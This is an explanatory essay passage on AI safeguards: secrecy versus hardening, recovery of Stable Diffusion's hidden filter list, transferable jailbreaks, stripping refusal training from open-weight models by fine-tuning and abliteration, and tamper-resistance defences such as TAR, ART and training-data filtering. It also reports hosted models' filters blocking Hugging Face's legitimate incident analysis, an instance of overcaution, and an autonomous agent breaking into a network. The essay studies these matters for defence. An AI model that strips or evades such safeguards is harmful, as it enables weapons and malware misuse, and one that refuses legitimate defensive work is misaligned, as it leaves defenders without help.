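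Pavlovic pointed out that nobody had made the same adjustment for skill. Cryptographers still assume that attackers will find any program that could break a system, but real attackers are limited as programmers too. An attack that runs in a second might take years to devise. If so, a defender can gain some security from a system that is hard to figure out, just as he does from a cipher that is slow to break.

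Pavlovic also asked whether a system could become more secure by learning from an attacker's probes for weaknesses and adapting, since each probe gives the defender information about the attacker's methods. In this kind of game, secrecy doesn't have to last forever, as long as the defender learns and adapts faster than the attacker.

This suits hosted filters rather well, because the provider can see every request, including the failed ones, and use them to train the next version. It doesn't suit a filter that people run on their own computers, because the developer never sees their attempts.

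Cryptographers trust a cipher because many capable people have spent years trying to break it in public. One weakness of Pavlovic's argument is that there is no similar way to measure how hard a system is to figure out, and the person who built it is badly placed to judge. The argument also depends on skill staying scarce, but AI systems now supply programming skill.

### A break-even calculation

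A made-up example shows how secrecy compares with hardening, which means making a safeguard hold against someone who knows how it works. Suppose that discovering a filter's secret takes 200 hours. Whoever does the work then shares the result with all *N* attackers, so secrecy adds an average of 200/*N* hours to each attack. Hardening the filter instead adds 2 hours to every attack, whatever anyone knows or shares. The two are equal when

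200/*N* = 2, so *N* = 100.

| Attackers who share the discovery | Hours added by secrecy, per attacker | Hours added by hardening, per attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 2 |

Secrecy is more useful than hardening against a few attackers who work alone, but less useful against a crowd. A bank with a custom system might have ten serious attackers, while a popular chatbot has far more than 100 people trying to get past its filters. With 1,000 attackers, secrecy adds 12 minutes per attacker.

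The average effort per attacker is misleading because someone has to spend the full 200 hours before anyone else benefits. If every attacker values success at 50 hours of effort and they can't pool their work or pay each other, none of them will start, and the secret will hold even against 1,000 attackers. One enthusiast who enjoys the puzzle, or one criminal who can sell the answer, is enough to change that.

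Secrecy adds more work for attackers if the provider regularly replaces the secret, because somebody has to rediscover each new version. The added work per attack then depends on the number of attackers per version. Suppose 1,000 people attack over a year and the provider changes the filter every week. Each version faces about 19 attackers, and secrecy adds about 10 hours to each attack, compared with 12 minutes if the filter never changed. The break-even point for the year rises from 100 attackers to 5,200.

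An expiring secret also gives attackers a deadline. If a secret expires after a week and takes one person five 40-hour weeks to find, that person will never find it in time. Six people who can divide the work will, with about a day left to use it.

These gains disappear if the new version resembles the old one. If an attacker who understood last week's filter needs only 20 hours to work out this week's, then with 19 attackers per version, secrecy adds about one hour per attack, and hardening is again the better choice. Weekly changes also make more work for the provider, which has to check each time that the new filter still blocks what it should.

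A developer could both harden the filter and keep it secret, which would add 2 + 200/*N* hours to each attack. That is the better option as long as secrecy doesn't weaken the hardening. But if publishing the design would let outside researchers find enough flaws to raise the hardening from 2 hours to 3, secrecy has to add more than that extra hour to be the better choice, which it does only when there are fewer than 200 attackers. The decision therefore depends on how much outsiders would improve the filter, and nobody can look that number up.

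### The hidden list in Stable Diffusion's filter

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model released in 2022, makes pictures from written descriptions. It came with a filter that checked each finished picture against a set of forbidden concepts and withheld the picture if it came too close to any of them. The filter's code was public, so everyone knew where it acted, but the developers did not publish the names of the concepts. They supplied the concepts only as lists of numbers, which the filter could compare with a picture but a person could not read.

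Javier Rando and colleagues recovered the list that year using only the public download, and published their findings in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They found that the filter was designed to block sexual content but not violence or gore. They also complained that poor documentation made it hard for developers building on the model to understand the filter's limits or improve it.

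The hidden list had none of the properties a key needs. Every user had the same list, the developers could not replace it on other people's computers, and anyone could study it offline without being noticed. In Swire's terms, attackers could try as often as they liked, learn from each attempt, and share the answer permanently.

Someone running Stable Diffusion at home could delete the filter without knowing what was on its list. The list therefore mattered mainly on websites that ran the model for other people and kept the filter on, where users might want to know what would get through. The owners of those websites needed the list just as much, because they might have assumed that the filter covered violence, which it did not. There may have been a decent reason to obscure the list, since a published list of sexual terms is unpleasant and could help someone evade the filter. But the list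 stayed secret for months at most, and the secrecy also hid this large gap from people who could have fixed it.

### AI agents and memory chips

Recent work on computer memory suggests that design secrets are getting easier to uncover. Memory chips store data as electrical charges in rows of cells. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows so often that it disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows and changes data it has no permission to touch. Chip makers build in defences against this and keep many of the details secret.

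Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, tested whether the secrecy helps. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, set AI agents against seven defences at three levels of knowledge:

- **White box:** the agent has the details of the defence.
- **Grey box:** the agent has some of them.
- **Black box:** the agent has to work without them.

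Saroiu and colleagues asked the agents to find memory access patterns that would change stored data or slow the computer. The agents could slow it by forcing the defence to do as much protective work as possible or by stalling the memory controller, which manages traffic to the chips. The agents achieved these goals however much information the researchers withheld. The researchers concluded that designers should not count secrecy as a layer of defence.

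The seven defences were "underprovisioned", meaning they had fewer resources than full protection would require, and each had a weakness to find. The experiment is therefore good evidence that secrecy doesn't stop a capable agent from breaking a weak defence, but it doesn't show whether agents can break a strong one. Agents succeeded at every level, but black-box agents may have needed many more attempts, in which case secrecy would still have delayed them.

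Attackers have also beaten secret defences without AI agents. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) describes two earlier programs, TRRespass and Blacksmith, that did this to defences inside memory chips without any knowledge of the design. They tried one access pattern after another until something worked. Agents seem to make this kind of search more general, since a person doesn't have to write a new program for each kind of defence. That weakens Pavlovic's argument, which relied on attackers being limited as programmers.

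In the break-even example, suppose that agents cut the time needed for discovery from 200 hours to 10. Secrecy then beats hardening only if fewer than five attackers share the result. But agents might also speed up attacks on the hardened filter. If they cut both times to a twentieth, the break-even point stays at 100 attackers, and both defences are weaker. The Microsoft test covers only what agents can do against secrecy, so it doesn't show which time is falling faster.

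The comparison with AI safeguards is closest for filters that ship with open-weight models, because an agent can test them on its own hardware, as it can a memory chip. An agent that needs 50 attempts might succeed against the chip, but on a hosted service it might lose its account before succeeding.

Memory chips also provide an example of the opposite approach. *From Fleet to Lab* analyses Sigries, a Rowhammer defence in production use whose security model assumes that attackers know the algorithm and all its settings. The analysis still found a new vulnerability, and the paper proposes a replacement design, FiRM, to fix it. One version of FiRM gives a firm guarantee and needs less than two-thirds of the storage. When a design is open, people who publish fixes can find its flaws, not just people who don't.

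Secrecy can also hinder other defenders. Chip makers don't reveal how they arrange the rows inside a chip, and *The Price of Secrecy* (Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar, 2022) describes how this hampers engineers who want to build Rowhammer protection into the memory controller. Because the engineers don't know which rows are neighbours, their defences are less efficient and leave vulnerabilities. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's hosted model has a similar problem. If it doesn't know what the provider's filter covers, it may duplicate some checks and leave out others.

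### Weaknesses that carry over from open models

A hosted model whose details are secret may still share weaknesses with public models, because developers train their models in similar ways and on overlapping text. Andy Zou and colleagues found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that attacks developed on open-weight models often worked on hosted ones too, and more often on OpenAI's models than on others. They suggested that this difference arose because the open model they used was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers.

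This matters for secrecy because attackers can practise privately on a downloaded model, without paying fees, losing accounts or giving the provider anything to learn from. They contact the hosted model only at the end, with attempts that already have a fair chance of working. In Swire's model, limits on repeated attacks favour hosted filters, but those limits apply only to this last step.

Those results are three years old, and they concern refusal training, which open and hosted models share. They are weaker evidence about a separate filter on the provider's servers, which has no exact counterpart in a downloaded model. Attacks also seem to carry over less well as developers train against known ones, although in OpenAI's test some prompts written to defeat earlier models still got past Astra's refusal training.

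## Removing safeguards from open-weight models

An attacker who practises on a downloaded model before attacking a hosted one still has to get past the provider's filters. If the downloaded model is good enough for his purpose, he can modify and use that instead. Its only safeguard is usually refusal training, and he can remove most of the training's effect without losing much of what the model knows.

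### Why refusal and knowledge come apart

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If that text includes chemistry textbooks, the model's parameters will hold a good deal of chemistry. Refusal training comes later and uses far less material. The developer gives the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the parameters until the model usually declines such requests. This does not remove the chemistry, some of which the model needs to tell a dangerous request from a homework question.

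*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. Fine-tuning usually adds what they call a "wrapper", a thin layer of new behaviour over the old abilities, and a little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

If refusal training is a wrapper, taking it off should make a model far more likely to answer harmful questions but leave its score on a knowledge test about the same. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, ran this comparison on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They gave each model two sets of questions before and after removing its safeguards:

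- **Knowledge:** nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The topics are relevant to weapons and attacks, but the questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them.
- **Compliance:** 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A separate AI grader judged whether the model had answered or refused.

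The researchers also kept refusals from affecting the knowledge score. They recorded which of the four options the model rated most probable, so they could score its answer even when it would have refused to give one.

Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' knowledge scores. As released by Meta, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biological-weapons requests, compared with up to 95% after removal. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

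Clumsy retraining can still damage a model. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically got 10 to 30 percentage points worse. The losses were smaller in larger models, which an attacker would probably prefer. A second method left the answers about as good as before, so an attacker doesn't have to accept the damage.

These results concern ordinary refusal training. They don't cover models whose developers kept dangerous material out of the training text or tried to make the safeguards resist tampering.

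### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as its developer released it and the same model without its safeguards. By effective dangerous capabilities they mean the capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. Measuring this directly would require a set of realistic weapons questions with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such set, and publishing one would be dangerous in itself, so they estimated it from their two tests:

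effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

If accuracy *a* stays the same while compliance rises from *c*₀ to *c*₁, the safety gap is *a*(*c*₁ − *c*₀).

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). The table shows how this increase affects the gap if both models comply with 5% of harmful requests before removal and 95% after. These compliance rates are round numbers near the ends of the range that Dombrowski and colleagues report, not their results for the two models.

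| Model size | Accuracy | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.028 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.043 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

The gap widens in this example only because the larger model has more knowledge. The table probably understates how much it widens, because random guessing among four options scores 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, the accuracies become 40% and 80%, and the gap doubles from 0.36 to 0.72.

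Most of the released Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, because refusals improved along with knowledge. A developer who tested only the released versions could conclude that a large model was no more dangerous than a small one. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends such tests, on the grounds that a worst-case assessment has to include what people could do with the model after malicious fine-tuning.

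The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the estimate. They assumed that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones on related topics, and the estimate will be too high if that is wrong. They also studied only two model families. The use of multiple-choice questions is another limitation, since someone trying to make a weapon needs help with long practical work, and a model could score well on the questions but still be bad at that work.

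### How many altered models there are

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, published tests of altered models. The Financial Times used a freely available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times story. The altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

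In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied with harmful requests much more often than related models even before anyone altered it, so the newspaper could have picked a harder case.

The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025 and had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. All three figures are his own claims, and he has an interest in the tool seeming popular.

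In a separate count, NPR found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered with one recent method, compared with about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*).

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 minutes | Financial Times | Time to alter one model, Llama 3.3 |
| Over 3,500 models | The tool's author | Models made with his tool |
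| 13 million downloads | The tool's author | Downloads of those models |
| 90 minutes | The tool's author | Time from Gemma 4's release to its alteration |
| Over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024 | NPR | Models on Hugging Face altered with one method |

The first two counts of models probably overlap, so adding them together would count some models twice. NPR's figure also leaves out models altered in other ways. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that models altered with the recent method outnumber the rest on Hugging Face, so the full total could be almost twice NPR's figure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise reports thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

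The 6,000 altered models may be a small share of what is available. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*), and 6,000 is about 0.3% of two million. Many of the 6,000 could also be near-duplicates, since people often upload the same model in several sizes and formats. Downloads are a better guide to demand, although the 13 million downloads may count the same person more than once.

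The counts also don't show what people do with these models, because a model running on a home computer doesn't send usage data to anyone. NPR found only anecdotes: X users who claimed to have made pornography, a cybercrime forum user who recommended the tool to another user planning scam calls, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI.

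Removing safeguards has become much cheaper. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that the job used to need a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. His company sells protection against this kind of misuse, and a laptop like that could handle only small models. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't alter the 405-billion-parameter Llama with their standard software on eight data-centre processors, and had to work separately on a compressed version. The safety gap is therefore widest in models that few people can alter or even run at home.

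### What publicity adds

Refusal training was already public knowledge in 2024, when Hugging Face had about 600 models altered with the recent method. If a public description were enough to make people remove a safeguard, most of the growth should have come earlier. Since 2024, people have published automated tools that let users alter models without understanding how refusal works. Better open-weight models have also appeared, which gives people more reason to alter them, and the counts can't separate the two effects. Either way, publicity about the attack explains the rise better than publicity about the safeguard does.

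Anyone who has all of a model's parameters can test it as often as they like and examine the whole computation behind each answer, so its developer can hide little from them. The tool's author says he needed only 90 minutes with Gemma 4, which would have left little time to study how Google had trained it. If he is right, the same approach works on new models because refusal training has similar effects in all of them. Google told the Financial Times that this is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Keeping the details of one model's training secret would do little to protect it from a method that doesn't depend on them.

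Secrecy would have to work very well to matter, because attackers can share the altered model as well as the method, and people who download the model don't have to repeat any of the work. By the author's figures, altered models have averaged about 3,700 downloads each. Spread over that many downloads, the 200 hours of discovery in the earlier break-even example would come to about three minutes per download.

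Secrecy might help with a safeguard that gives no sign of acting. A developer could train a model to answer certain dangerous questions with plausible errors instead of a refusal. A novice who didn't know about this might never look for the safeguard, though an expert would probably notice the errors. The errors could also mislead an honest researcher, who would have nobody to ask for an exemption.

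### Whether "removed first" is the right description

The Singapore Consensus describes external safeguards such as filters as trivial to disable, so someone running an open-weight model at home usually faces only refusal training. They may well remove that training before doing any harm, but when it is the only safeguard, there is no order of removal to explain.

Most people who use altered models didn't remove the safeguards themselves. If the tool author's figures are roughly right, about 3,500 removals led to 13 million downloads. Bengio and colleagues noted that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but this is less reassuring because ready-made copies make the skill unnecessary. A curious user who would never have retrained a model might download one that somebody else has altered.

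Developers sometimes weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless. Dombrowski and colleagues include this possibility in their toolkit, with a scenario in which a well-meaning developer adapts a model for an ordinary task, accidentally weakens its refusals, and then publishes it or offers it as a service that malicious users can reach.

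Of the three readings of the claim, only the one about timing fits open-weight models, and it fits rather trivially. Little evidence suggests that documenting a safeguard causes its removal, and there are no known hidden safeguards to compare with documented ones for survival. A more accurate claim would be that one person removes the safeguard and many people share the result.

### The case for open weights

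Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Schwartz told NPR that altered models can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. The tool's author argues more broadly that a few large companies decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing distribution of power will become permanent. This is a serious concern, but it supports wide access to capable models more strongly than it supports removing every refusal, since refusing to help plan a bombing does little to entrench anyone's power.

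The best-known example of defenders needing an open-weight model comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which required submitting many real attack commands. They first tried hosted models, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the network.

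Hugging Face doesn't report altering GLM-5.2, so this was not a case of safeguard removal. The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The experience does show that strict filters hinder defenders, sometimes when they most need help.

There is more than one way to reduce this problem. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI, whose technology was behind the intruding agent, later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of giving everyone the same refusals. But a company under attack can't wait for approval. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready on one's own computers before an attack, and a company could also apply for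 trusted access in advance.

A week after Hugging Face's disclosure, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions on open models. Ergocun's *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (2026) reports 25 initial signatories. Over 70 had signed three days later, when IT-Online published *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), and more than 270 had signed by August 3. The signatories include Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, although IT-Online describes OpenAI as lobbying for more restrictions. Many of the signatories make, host or sell hardware for open-weight models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

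The signatories concede that a developer can't control a model after release, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They make three main arguments about safety:

- Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.
- Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.
- Outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can inspect, as they do with open-source software.

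Openness helps most when the user would be the victim of a weakness, so the comparison with open-source software works for only some weaknesses. If researchers find a flaw that lets a stranger take over a web server, the server's owner wants the repair. But a person who wants answers to weapons questions will keep his old copy of a model when researchers find a better way to make models refuse. Researchers can still improve the next model, but they can't repair the copy he already has.

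A 2024 report by the NTIA, an agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The agency recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and act if they became more dangerous. The 6,000 altered models are relevant to that recommendation, but their number doesn't measure how much harm they cause.

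### Fine-tuning services

Gomes argues that restricting open weights would miss the main weakness, because hosted models that customers can fine-tune have it too. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents, and showed the same weakness in an open-weight Llama 2 model. Keeping the parameters secret doesn't protect refusal training if customers can still fine-tune the model.

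*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes the problem as shared by hosted and open-weight models, but says removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The older figures don't clearly support the cost claim, since the attack on the hosted model cost less than 20 cents while the limit for the large Llama 2 model was $200. Those experiments used different models and methods, so they can't show which kind is cheaper to alter in general. The point about irreversibility is stronger, because the provider of a hosted model can keep its filters in place, check a customer's examples before training, test the resulting model, and delete it if something goes wrong.

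Gomes also warns that restrictions could push users towards informal channels and foreign providers with less oversight. The evidence is indirect and includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show people evading other restrictions, but not what would happen if developers stopped releasing the parameters of their most capable models.

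Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to meet that threshold. A rule based on computing power will therefore miss the removals that need the least of it, whether a customer pays a hosted service to do them or does them at home.

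## Making open-weight safeguards hard to remove

Developers can't stop people from altering an open-weight model, but they can try to make its safeguards harder to remove, or to ensure that removing them leaves the attacker with a model of little use. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for hardening a model against changes to its parameters.

### What a safeguard has to survive

No safeguard can survive every change, because an attacker with enough money could train a new model. A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little unless the developer specifies which changes the safeguard survives and how much computing power and data the attacker can use. Researchers test fine-tuning most, but an attacker can also edit the parameters directly, without further training.

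Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set such limits. They assumed an attacker who has all the parameters, fine-tunes the model for a few hundred steps, typically 500, and won't spend a large share of the original training cost. A step is one small adjustment to the model after it processes a batch of examples. They did not try to defend against jailbreaks.

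The protected model also has to remain useful. Replacing all its parameters with random numbers would make its safeguards impossible to undo, but would destroy the model's capabilities.

A developer can try to make a model refuse dangerous requests or lack the dangerous knowledge needed to answer them. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. If the model never had it, an attacker has to teach it, which takes data and expertise he may not have.

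Many methods that seem to remove knowledge from a model only suppress it. Tamirisa and colleagues tested several on Llama 3 8B, using multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5%. One existing method cut this to 29.9%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.3% on average, restoring about four-fifths of the original model's margin over guessing. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning would hardly teach a model that much biology from nothing, so most of the knowledge had probably remained in the model.

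### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), has the developer attack the model repeatedly during training and adjust it so that the attacks work less well. For dangerous knowledge, it works like this:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses its knowledge of a dangerous subject.
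2. He makes a temporary copy and fine-tunes it for 64 steps on material about that subject, as an attacker might.
3. He measures how much use the attacked copy would be to the attacker.
4. He works out which small change to the original parameters would have made the attacked copy less useful. To save computing, he treats the attack as a fixed shift in the parameters instead of tracing the effect through all 64 steps.
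5. He combines that change with a correction that protects the model's ordinary abilities, and applies both to the original model.
6. He discards the copy and starts again with another simulated attack, 750 times in all.

In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise

*a* · E[*T*(attack(*θ*))] + *b* · *R*(*θ*).

attack(*θ*) is the model's parameters after a simulated attack, and *T* is a penalty for how useful the attacked model is for harm. E is the average over the simulated attacks. *R* is a penalty that grows if the unattacked model gets worse at ordinary text or its internal calculations on that text move away from where they started. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each penalty counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1.

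The weights on the two penalties determine how much ordinary ability the developer gives up. Suppose the tampering penalty has a weight of 4 and the ordinary-ability penalty has a weight of 1. A version of the model with a tampering penalty of 0.5 and an ordinary-ability penalty of 0.2 has a total of 4 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.2. Another version, with penalties of 0.3 and 0.8, has a total of 4 × 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.0. Training will favour the second version because its total is lower, although it is worse at everyday work.

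The choice of *T* mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker soon recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, which makes the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible next words. The simulated attacker then eventually made little progress at any point in the attack.

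Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The average biology score after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the older method, and the chemistry and computer-security scores stayed within four percentage points of random guessing. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, a Llama 3 model with ordinary refusal training gave harmful answers to 72.5% of test requests, and TAR lowered this only to 63.9% (61.7% elsewhere in the paper). TAR also lowered the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

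Later tests were less favourable to TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning. Those studies also found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing techniques of this kind. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) cites a finding by Zloczower and colleagues (2026) that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat this whole class of techniques while keeping the model's abilities intact.

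A likely reason is that TAR trains a model only against the attacks its developer thought to simulate. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found it less effective against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in training. They had also strengthened TAR against particular attacks that broke earlier versions, so a good score against those attacks is weaker evidence of durability. Qi and colleagues concluded that durability tests mislead unless testers design their attacks against the defended model, an approach consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

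### Five defences and two kinds of tampering

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) compared TAR with four other defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuning attack used 1,000 examples, only a tenth of them harmful. An automated judge then counted the model's harmful answers to a set of harmful requests.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success after fine-tuning |
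| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training only | – | 76.6% |
| RepNoise | Turns the model's internal representation of harmful text into noise | 75.8% |
| SEAM | Makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities | 73.4% |
| Booster | Trains the model against simulated attacks | 71.8% |
| Vaccine | Trains the model against simulated attacks | 56.8% |
| TAR | Trains the model against simulated attacks | 50.4% |

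Vaccine and TAR helped noticeably, while RepNoise, SEAM and Booster made little difference to this attack, although all five were designed to withstand fine-tuning.

Kuo and colleagues also tried abliteration, a direct edit to the parameters that suppresses refusals without further training. It succeeded on 99% of requests when the model had only its refusal training, and on 79% to 98% with one of the five defences. These rates are high partly because a request counted as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit got a harmful answer. But in tests of SEAM and TAR, ten versions chosen in advance still achieved, on average, about 85% of the full set's success rate.

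The researchers then built a defence against the edit, called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It works much like TAR, but the developer simulates the edit instead of a fine-tuning attack. At each step, the developer finds the most damaging version of the edit, applies it to a copy of the model, and adjusts the original so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful text.

| Defence | Success after fine-tuning | Success after the edit |
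| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training only | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning, and with TAR alone the edit still worked on 83% of requests. Combining them worked fairly well against both attacks, so the combination is better than either defence alone if the developer doesn't know which attack to expect.

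The defence is still weak. An attacker would choose the more effective method, the edit, and get harmful answers to 67% of requests. He could also make two altered copies, one by each method, and put every request to both. If the two methods failed independently, he would get answers to about 81% (1 − 0.57 × 0.33), but the true figure could be anywhere from 67% to 100%, depending on how much the failures overlap. He can also reword a request that fails, and no provider can close his account.

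These figures mean that the combination can't justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without its refusals. It might stop a curious user who gives up after a few attempts, but one person's altered copy can serve thousands of others, so the defence also has to withstand the most determined attacker.

The judge assessed whether answers were harmful, not whether they were correct, so 67% isn't the share of requests for which an attacker would get working instructions. The figures also come from one model and one set of requests, and other models may well do worse. On Google's much smaller Gemma 3 1B, ART alone cut the edit's success from 93% to 49%, but adding ART to TAR cut it only from 76% to 55%.

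The harm to honest users varied too. ART raised Gemma's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, but adding ART to TAR cut such refusals from 13.5% to 5%. TAR did more damage to the larger Llama model, whose score on a general-knowledge test fell from 68.0% to 47.4%, so few people would choose it over an unprotected model of the same size.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder, so developers can't simply wait for newer models to resist removal better.

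Kuo and colleagues say all these defences are weak because the knowledge remains in the model. They conclude that robust safeguards will have to remove that knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training text

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from acquiring the knowledge in the first place by filtering its training text in two stages, using biology as their example. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from more than 24,000 documents on biology with possible military uses. A program then searched the training text for these terms and kept any document containing fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the documents. Many of the flagged documents were ordinary biology, so in the second stage a small classifier decided which ones to drop.

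The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors and accounted for less than 1% of the computing used for training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, on which someone could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. To correct for this, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that did not show the options side by side.

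The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, and no better than chance on the version without visible options. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could survive. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

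The result fits the distinction between suppressed and missing knowledge, although the 300 million tokens were equal to only about 0.05% of the models' original training data.

Even so, the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. The test therefore shows resistance to an attack that a determined hobbyist could afford. An expert group could spend far more and choose its material better, and the experiment doesn't show how much more it would need to spend to succeed.

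#### When the attacker supplies the facts

Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without those summaries. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting a model to a search engine.

The researchers point out that the model may add little for someone who can find the right paper, because that person could read it without help. This is a fair point about a trained biologist, but a novice might find the paper and not understand it, and language models are good at explaining difficult text.

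Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped it resist answering even when the answer was in the text it had just read. But an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text defeated every defence in the study, including this combination.

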